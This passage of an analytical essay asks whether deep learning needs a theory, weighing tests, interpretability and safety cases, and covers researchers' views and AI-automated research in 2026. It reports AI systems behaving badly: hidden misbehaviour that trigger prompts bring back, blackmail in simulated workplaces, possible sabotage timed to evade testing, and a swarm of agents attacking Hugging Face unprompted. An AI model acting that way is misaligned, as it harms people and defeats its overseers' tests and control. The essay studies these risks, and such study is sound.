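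Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Prompts that resembled the inoculation instruction could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written-out reasoning, which is closer to how companies train models. Anthropic had also seen a similar problem in its reward-hacking study, where further training made a model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

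These results weaken the case for fixing failures by experiment alone, but less than they may seem to, because Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden failures through better testing. They guessed that a prompt resembling the training data would trigger the failures. Li and colleagues' distance measure could make such guesses more systematic. However, a developer who doesn't know which of a model's billions of training examples are harmful can't guess what the trigger will look like.

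Rare failures are a problem even without a trigger. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer in 10,000. A test that collects 100 answers to each of eight questions has a 92% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but if the model gives a million answers a day, about 100 of them will be dangerous.

Developers and governments have responded by searching more widely for alignment failures. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its earlier blackmail tests, but its researchers still find worrying behaviour when they put models in new simulated workplaces. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research and found no sabotage. It cautions that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

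### How much of a model to explain

Interpretability has the most to offer here, because researchers might find a harmful tendency inside a model before it affects the answers. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active in some experiments before the ordinary test showed any misbehaviour.

Amodei wants something much more complete, the equivalent of an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. By 2025 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's features at most. He expected interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but feared this would be too late, because he thought extremely powerful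 AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

Interpretability researchers differ over how much of a model they need to explain. Some have the ambitious goal of a full account of its mechanisms, while others take a pragmatic approach, building partial tools and judging them by whether they help with a particular problem. Wang and colleagues' work illustrates the pragmatic approach, since they could control a failure by changing one feature out of 2.1 million without having to understand the rest. Amodei describes another example, in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

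The pragmatic approach has produced more results so far, but both examples started from a known flaw. Wang and colleagues found their feature by comparing a normal model with one that they knew had gone wrong. A partial tool can show that a harmful feature is active, but it can't rule out others. Doing so would require something much closer to the complete account that proponents of the ambitious view want, and nobody knows whether such an account is achievable for a large model.

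### Safety cases before training

If neither tests nor interpretability can rule out every failure, developers have to decide how much evidence is enough. Safety-critical industries often do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make this argument and support it with evidence, so critics don't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

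Requiring a safety case before a large training run would go further, because a model can do harm during training, as OpenAI's trouble with its unreleased model suggests. To make that case, a developer might argue that the new model won't be capable of serious harm, can't reach anything important, or won't try to cause any.

The model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it or look inside it. A developer can argue that it will lack dangerous abilities only by forecasting its abilities, which is much less reliable than forecasting loss. The developer can argue that it won't misbehave only by extrapolating from earlier or smaller models. Betley's results show that such extrapolation can mislead, since GPT-4o mini answered the standard questions harmlessly after the training that made GPT-4o recommend antifreeze.

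A theory of training would be more useful here than interpretability if it could predict which tendencies a model will learn from its data and rewards. Learning mechanics focuses on aggregate quantities and is not designed to do this. Li and colleagues' measure comes closer, but it needs a pretrained model and a dataset that someone already suspects.

Developers can reduce the problem by dividing a training run into stages and making a new case at each checkpoint, when they have a model to test and examine. The case for starting the run would still have to rest mostly on containment, which engineers can test before training begins. They don't need to know what the model will learn to check whether a program can reach the internet from inside a sealed system.

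## Who changed their mind between 2017 and 2026?

Nobody can calculate in advance what a large model will learn, so people who argue about theory often appeal to the judgement of well-known researchers. Researchers have changed their minds only if they now answer the same question differently, so an advocate of scaling who begins to doubt it, or a theorist who takes a job at an AI company, may not have done so. Many reported changes of mind fail that test, because "scaling" can mean larger pretraining runs or any use of more compute, and "theory" can mean anything from a theorem to a rough idea of why a trick works.

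Few prominent researchers changed their minds in these years about whether deep learning needed a theory. Several changed their views on other questions, mostly how far larger models would take the field or how dangerous AI had become.

### The alchemy dispute after 2017

Rahimi's emphasis shifted within days of his talk. On stage he had asked for systems "built on top of verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge" (Synced, 2017). In his reply to LeCun, he wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." A colleague, Moritz Hardt, had told him a year earlier to fix the problem himself, and LeCun gave the same advice. Rahimi answered that a small group had found it hard to make progress and that the talk was a plea for help. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, he and Recht wrote that they had meant alchemy as a method that gets practical results, "not as a pejorative".

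Their best-known statements date from 2017 and 2018, before OpenAI published its scaling laws, so they can't show whether scaling changed either man's mind. Other people later repeated the charge and changed it. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to describe neural networks with a very abstract branch of mathematics, cites Rahimi when it compares the field to alchemy. It adds a prediction Rahimi hadn't made, that machine learning's lack of a general mathematical theory "clearly hampers future progress".

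LeCun hasn't changed his mind about the charge that deep learning is alchemy. In 2017 he conceded that "we need better understanding of our methods", but thought invention usually came first. He developed the point about two years later in a talk, "The Epistemology of Deep Learning", which *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* summarizes. He classed deep learning as an engineering science, in which people invent things by intuition, tinkering and luck, and theory either follows or develops alongside. A 2021 Quanta Magazine column cited him against the comparison with alchemy. In 2023 he still blamed "blind trust in theoretical results" for most researchers' dismissal of neural networks from 1995 to 2010.

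Thomas Krendl Gilbert, the machine ethicist who had revived the charge that year, replied to LeCun's history by telling VentureBeat that earlier engineers built on natural science. The builder of a dam can rely on known forces whatever the dam's size, he said, whereas large language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". LeCun's steam engine is a counterexample to the claim about earlier engineers, and scaling laws describe in detail how size affects a model's loss. Gilbert's objection is stronger for abilities and behaviour, which those laws don't cover.

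### Sutskever and the "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever's view of scale clearly changed. He co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the best-known advocates of larger models.

Sutskever used the word "alchemy" in a talk in Palo Alto in May 2023, according to a transcript given to VentureBeat. He meant it approvingly, whereas Rahimi had used it as a warning. People sometimes quote Sutskever as admitting that deep learning is alchemy, but the remark wasn't a concession. Asked whether ChatGPT surprised him even though he had built it, he answered that "what we build is a process which builds the thing", and compared that process to a refinery that extracts the secrets of the data. He called the result "so mysterious" that one could study it for years.

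In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever accepted the same "test of time" award that Rahimi and Recht had won seven years earlier. He told the audience that pretraining as they knew it would end because data was running out, since there is only one internet to train on. He left open what should come next.

Sutskever went further in November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he now saw a return to research, "just with big computers". He did not think 100 times more scale would transform everything, though he still expected it to make a difference.

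He explained the age of scaling partly in terms of money. A company that spends more on pretraining knows it will get something in return, while a company that pays researchers to look for ideas may get nothing. As a result, he said, "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone did the same thing. He argued that testing a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckoned were equivalent to about two processors from 2025.

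He was most troubled that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, he said, will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the published tests. A model can then score very well on the tests and still fail at ordinary work. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one. When the programmer asks it to fix the second bug, it brings back the first.

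Sutskever wasn't calling for theory. He expected researchers to work as they had in the earlier age of research, which he described as "Let's try this and this and this", until something interesting happened. That is close to the practice Rahimi complained about. Sutskever did hint at something more theoretical. People learn mathematics and programming well, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them, so he inferred that human learning relies on some better general principle. He said he had opinions about this principle but couldn't discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. Nobody outside his company can therefore assess it. He seemed to want it for building a new kind of learner, not for explaining the existing ones.

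Sutskever's incentives changed along with his views. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he had a reason to praise scale. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, can't outspend its rivals, which gives him a reason to say that ideas matter more than compute. It had raised $3 billion, and Patel pointed to estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that rivals divide their compute among many products and projects, but he conceded that building the very best system takes more compute.

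The change is also smaller if one defines "scaling" broadly. Sutskever had heard that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but said, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." Someone who does call it scaling could describe the same years as a switch from one kind of scaling to another. Sutskever also remained confident in neural networks. When Patel suggested that a certain quantity might be too hard for a network to learn, he replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

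### Old doubts about language models

Three other critics of language models are easy to mistake for people who changed their minds. One is Richard Sutton. Many readers came to see language models as the best example of the argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". In September 2025, also in an interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models learn mainly by imitating what people have written, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. That surprised some admirers of the essay, but Sutton had not changed his view. He had always objected to relying on human knowledge, including in the essay.

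Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published a long list of deep learning's limits in January 2018 and announced in March 2022 that the field was hitting a wall. Models improved enormously after that, so his forecast was wrong or at least very early. He still holds his main position, that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. His complaint that networks cope badly with situations unlike their training data resembles Sutskever's in 2025, but Sutskever wants a better way to train them, while Marcus thinks networks alone won't be enough.

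LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and by 2022 he was arguing that making them larger would not be enough. He prefers systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that works on them, so he also has a commercial interest in the question. His doubts are consistent with his 2017 reply to Rahimi, in which he defended the freedom to invent things before anyone can explain them. He still defends that freedom as he works on these different systems.

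### Theorists at AI companies

Telgarsky complained that theorists were leaving for applied work. Some of the best-known researchers in this history did join or found AI companies. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, co-founded Anthropic, and Greg Yang, who led the work on muP, co-founded xAI in 2023.

Dan Roberts, a physicist and co-author of the book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, explained his move in *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He recorded the conversation in 2024, on his second-to-last day at Sequoia, before he left for OpenAI and helped develop o1. He compared the state of deep learning to the age of steam. Engineers built steam engines and measured pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists later derived the laws relating these quantities from the statistics of molecules. They could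 also calculate where the simplest law goes wrong. Roberts hopes to do the same for neural networks, with weights in place of molecules and the network's answers in place of temperature.

Roberts still believed this when he left for OpenAI. He expected scaling to meet an economic limit before a physical one, and said that there was "high leverage to be had in the ideas". He was rejecting only a strong form of the scaling hypothesis, "it's just the scaling and it's not the ideas that matter", which few people hold. Even Sutton's essay, which Roberts cites as the argument for scale over ideas, recommends two ideas, search and learning. Roberts thought the answer was a balance between scale and ideas. He also suggested that scaling laws may come from the data, and that many designs would obey them if they had no serious flaws.

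Tomaso Poggio, a theorist of learning, draws on a similar history in Brain Inspired's *Principles of Intelligence and Learning*. He compares the current state of AI to the period of more than sixty years between Volta's invention of the battery and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. People found many uses for electricity in that period, but Maxwell's equations led to far more inventions, including the computer. Poggio accepts that building came first, while LeCun uses this kind of history to defend building first, but Poggio argues from it that theory will eventually prove useful.

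Zico Kolter (2024) gave a keynote titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy* at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks, a few months after joining OpenAI's board. He already had reason to be modest about theorems, because five years earlier he and Nagarajan had shown that a standard proof method may be unable to explain why networks generalize. His lukewarm defense of Rahimi's alchemists suggests a change of emphasis at most.

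The clearest change of mind about theory was Lawrence Chan's, and it was in theory's favour. In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he said he was "(slightly) more positive" than before about the programme of Simon and colleagues. His case is unusual because theoretical results, rather than a new model or a new job, changed his mind.

### Seven researchers in 2023

Famous people who give many interviews are a poor sample of a field. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues put the same questions to seven researchers in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*. Six of them answered a question that asked why the field had made no progress towards understanding deep learning, and whether a theory would be useful to engineers.

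| Researcher | On progress in understanding | On the use of a theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kyunghyun Cho | There has been progress | It already helps people train networks |
| Andrew Gordon Wilson | There has been substantial progress | Some bounds can guide design |
| Preetum Nakkiran | There has been progress, though less formal than he had hoped | It will almost certainly help eventually |
| Zachary Lipton | Theory has not caught up with the practice of 2014 | That depends on what the theory analyses |
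| Max Welling | People may never follow how some systems reason | Certifying a system for its purpose may be enough |
| Alex Smola | Understanding such functions in general is "mission impossible" | No direct answer |

The first three rejected the question's premise, but they cited different kinds of understanding. Cho's example was the vanishing gradient, in which the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many layers. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio studied the problem through the 1990s, and engineers now reduce it with connections that skip layers. Wilson listed bounds and explanations of overfitting. Nakkiran counted engineers' intuitions as understanding. He argued that if nobody understood anything, developers would have no idea how a network would behave after they added one parameter.

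Nakkiran's standard is low enough that the alchemists would have met it too. He was more helpful on why a full theory is hard to state. Theorists must choose which networks it covers. A theory of every possible design would have to cover everything a computer can learn, while a theory of only the designs now in use would be a theory of transformers and might not apply to the next design.

Lipton was the most pessimistic of the six about theory, but he also thought people overestimated how much theory had explained before deep learning. Older methods had good theorems about how a program learns from its inputs. But in image recognition and similar fields, success depended mostly on inputs that experts designed by hand, and no theory explained how to choose them. Deep networks learn that step themselves, so theorists now had to explain something they had previously left to those experts.

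Others questioned how much explanation people need. Welling pointed out that he boards aeroplanes without knowing how their software works, but this is a weak comparison because the engineers who wrote the software do know. Cho's comparison with drugs is better. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose exact mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work for a defined condition in a defined group of patients. Knowing the mechanism would help doctors judge who else might benefit and what harm to expect. Language models have no similarly defined use, since people use them for almost anything.

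Welling also predicted that scaling would "saturate at some point", when data ran out or models became too expensive, and that researchers would return to modelling. This resembles what Sutskever said in an interview two years later, but Welling gave no date, so his forecast couldn't be proved wrong. The two men also expected different things. Welling wanted designs with better built-in assumptions about the data, while Sutskever wanted more attempts at new ideas.

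Goldblum and colleagues planned to repeat the survey, which would record changing opinion better than scattered interviews do. With only one round, it shows disagreement but not change. In his 2023 answer, Wilson had already made the main argument of his 2025 paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, including the claim that linear models reproduce double descent, so the paper was not a response to later events.

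### Changes of mind about danger

Several of the largest changes were about risk. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, he recalls realizing early that graphics processors made for video games were ideal for training networks, so he did not need scaling laws to convince him that more compute would help. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed it. He changed his mind about the timing because of what he saw large models do.

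Bengio also turned to safety in 2023, when he signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems. (The Bengio who worked on the random-label experiments is his brother Samy.) He has since supported research on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. This is closer to demanding a theory than anything Hinton or Sutskever asked for, but the guarantees would cover what a finished system can do, not necessarily how gradient descent produced it.

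Dario Amodei's position is the hardest to classify. He co-authored OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws and now runs one of the companies that have gained most from them. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that, since about that summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors, which he feared could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

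Amodei has changed his view of the right speed, but he has not come to oppose building larger models. In November, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, along with speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving AI. He also wrote that he had worked on AI's risks since 2016, so his concern long predates this proposal.

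Amodei's commercial interests make his motives hard to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leader benefits if all its rivals slow down together. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that the company had confidentially filed draft documents for the share sale. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from calling the essay a marketing ploy to saying that it did not go nearly far enough.

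Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators before any rival had agreed to. Sam Altman, who runs its main competitor, OpenAI, supported slowing down and promised to admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Altman's agreement doesn't prove that the danger is real, but it makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply seeking an advantage.

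Amodei's views on the need to understand AI models have changed less than his views on how fast to develop them. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and in November 2026 he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". He would use the extra time for interpretability, alignment and testing, none of which requires a mathematical theory of training. The 2020 paper's warning about relying on unexplained scaling laws was closer to a call for such a theory.

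He also wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This applies LeCun's argument to safety, since it says people had to build a system before they could learn much about it. But he made this judgement three years later, and his company was building the models throughout. Some of the insight was available sooner than he suggests, since the insecure-code experiment also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023.

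## Can understanding wait, or be left to AI systems?

Someone who agrees that a theory of deep learning would be valuable can still argue that there is no hurry. One argument is that science usually catches up with engineering, as thermodynamics caught up with the steam engine. Another is that AI systems will soon be able to work out the theory faster than people can.

### Between the steam engine and thermodynamics

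Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and Lord Kelvin set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Engineers greatly improved the engine in the meantime. Before Carnot was born, James Watt invented the separate condenser, which greatly reduced the fuel an engine burned by letting the cylinder stay hot between strokes.

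LeCun was therefore right about the order of events. But theory then gave engineers something that tinkering had not. Carnot's work led to a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 19%, however well the engine is built. With steam at 600°C, it is 65%. An engineer can use the formula to work out how much room for improvement is left and how to raise the limit. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

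Deep learning has no equivalent. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a lower limit on the loss, but only by fitting a curve, and nobody can calculate how far today's training methods are from the best possible ones.

Thermodynamics did much less for safety. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and in 1865, about 15 years after Clausius and Kelvin's work, an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people. The usual causes were corrosion, poor repairs and too little water. Better materials, inspections and construction codes made explosions rare. This history supports people who would rather make AI safe through testing and containment than wait for a theory.

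However, boiler tests worked partly because engineers had a simple theory of what they were testing. The stress in a boiler's wall is roughly

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

A boiler that survives 1.5 times its working pressure therefore has some margin in normal use, but passing a test gives a language model no such margin. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and these models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when asked to answer in a different format.

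The history of ships suggests that a technology can need more theory as it grows. According to a 2021 Quanta Magazine column, people built hulls from experience for thousands of years, until mechanical engines and higher speeds created a need for theory. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, date from the nineteenth century, but mathematicians still struggle with some of their basic properties.

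Theorists of deep learning are in a similar position. Unlike the early steam engineers, they know the equations that govern their systems, as Simon and colleagues point out. This helps, but the example of fluids shows that it may not be enough.

Thermodynamics succeeded because a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, describe an engine well whatever it is made of. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) calls it "tempting to speculate" that neural networks have a thermodynamics too, since their scaling laws depend only weakly on the architecture. A few quantities do predict a network's loss fairly well, but nobody knows whether a few would be enough to predict its abilities or behaviour.

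The steam engine analogy is least helpful on timing. More than a century passed between Newcomen's engine and Carnot's theory, and engines did much the same kinds of work throughout, whereas developers give language models new abilities and new freedom to act within months. Thermodynamics also developed because Carnot and his successors set out to explain the engine, so its history is a poor reason for researchers today to wait.

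### Is there a theory to wait for?

Waiting for a theory makes sense only if one is possible. Simon and colleagues reply to five objections from sceptics, four of which are about whether people can build a useful theory at all.

The first objection is that competent researchers have tried for decades to develop a theory of deep learning and failed. Simon and colleagues answer that successful deep learning is recent, so theorists have many new phenomena to explain and can check their ideas quickly by experiment. They add that the field has attracted people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop.

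The point about experiments is persuasive. Much of the earlier effort went into worst-case guarantees, and its failure is weak evidence against theories that predict average behaviour. The point about decades is weak, because a hopeless programme can also last for decades. But Simon and colleagues give sceptics a way to hold them to account by listing ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within ten years. These include predicting scaling exponents in advance and explaining why some optimizers work better than others.

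Another objection is that theorists understand only objects far more primitive than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of such models is far off, but argue that partial theories are already useful. Their examples include muP and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to estimate which training examples influenced a model's answer. They also argue that finding the right basic objects helps applied scientists ask better questions, as the discovery of atoms did.

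muP supports the first half of this reply. The comparison with atoms is more doubtful, because nobody has shown that theorists can combine their simple models into an account of a real network. The two main solvable models each leave out something essential. Deep linear networks have complicated training dynamics but can learn only straight-line relationships, while kernel methods can learn complicated functions but keep their features fixed. Real networks learn complicated functions by changing their features, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no general solvable model does both.

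Sceptics also say that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs to be studied at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and research on a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology.

This division of labour is sensible, but for anyone worried about safety, accepting it means accepting most of the objection. Physics helps biologists because they can often trace a biological process down to molecules, but researchers can't yet trace a model's tendency to deceive down to the equations of training. Simon and colleagues themselves say that meaningful concepts are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people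 use neural networks to do it.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that the field needs a theory of data, not of deep learning. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method can generalize on completely arbitrary data. Suppose each picture has one of two labels, and a program has seen the labels of some pictures. If every way of labelling the rest is equally likely, then whatever the program predicts for a new picture, it will be right half the time. Any explanation of why networks generalize therefore has to include something about the data, as the random-label experiments also showed.

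Simon and colleagues answer that theorists need both, and that learning mechanics includes a theory of data. They are right that both are needed, because an engineer couldn't use even a perfect description of English text to work out which learning rate will make a run diverge. But including a theory of data in the programme doesn't bring that theory any closer. They say that no one has yet found a simple way to characterize natural data, and they leave open which statistics of the data matter and whether the same ones matter for every model. Cagnetta and colleagues made a first attempt by predicting an exponent from word statistics, but others dispute their work.

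### AI systems as researchers

The fifth objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. In September 2026, two companies published measurements of the share of their research that AI systems already do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. However, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI also warns that code and experiments are easy to count but have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

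Anthropic's index rates AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached level 4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any of this work.

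Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Outsiders can't check either company's figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

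Even accurate figures of this kind can make research seem to have sped up more than it has. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In theoretical work, the parts left to people would include choosing the question and judging explanations, and these may be the slowest.

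Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) independently tested those skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question, close to the subject of alignment failures, was about the structure of the personas a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data of an unexpected kind. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate funds for experiments.

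The AI systems did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the systems would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small and weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

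Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result describes agents as of mid-2026 and may not last. But the agents' weaknesses are serious for a theorist, who has to decide whether a failed experiment refutes an idea or was only a poor test of it.

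### Proofs that few people can follow

AI systems have done much better in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 families of results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science.

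Mathematicians had hardly begun to check the proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Even if many of the results without Lean versions turn out to be wrong, the release suggests that AI systems could soon do much of the mathematical work in a theory of deep learning.

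Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can check a proof, and developers can train a model on any task a program can check. No program can yet judge whether an explanation of a neural network is the right one. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually be able to, since theirs kept rejecting the agents' drafts. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the test couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

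A proof can also leave the practical question open. In September OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains this as the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A shipbuilder couldn't use the answer to work out how much drag a hull will have. Similarly, a theorem about neural networks might not help engineers predict what they need to.

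None of the results that drew the most attention was about how neural networks learn. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released earlier, in August, also concerned old problems in neighbouring fields. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an October essay on mathematics done with language models, still describes many mysteries about how networks train and generalize, and encourages mathematicians to work on them. The agents in the persona study did produce one small finding about how networks learn, which was that fine-tuning a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly.

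Simon and colleagues argue against leaving the theory to AI. They say that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

The first reply is true but modest, because little of the measured progress can be traced to theory. The second is a forecast, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The agents' poor research judgement supports it, but the results in mathematics show how quickly an AI system can improve once its work is easy to check.

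Their third reply is the best, as the manuscripts show. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If AI systems produced an equally unintelligible theory of deep learning, people would have to trust its conclusions about safety, even though those conclusions came from the kind of system the theory was meant to help them judge.

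People could use some results from AI systems without understanding them. If an AI system produced a formula for the scaling exponent of a new design, engineers could check it by training a few models, without following the derivation. But tests couldn't establish that a model will never sabotage its overseers, because the failure might be too rare to appear in any of them. Lean could verify the steps of a proof, but someone would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions described the real model and whether its definition of sabotage was right.

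Leaving the theory to AI also assumes that understanding of the models will improve faster than the models themselves. The same AI agents can work on either task, and companies decide how to divide them. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, or about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it doesn't yet know how to get safely from there to AI systems that fully take over their own improvement.
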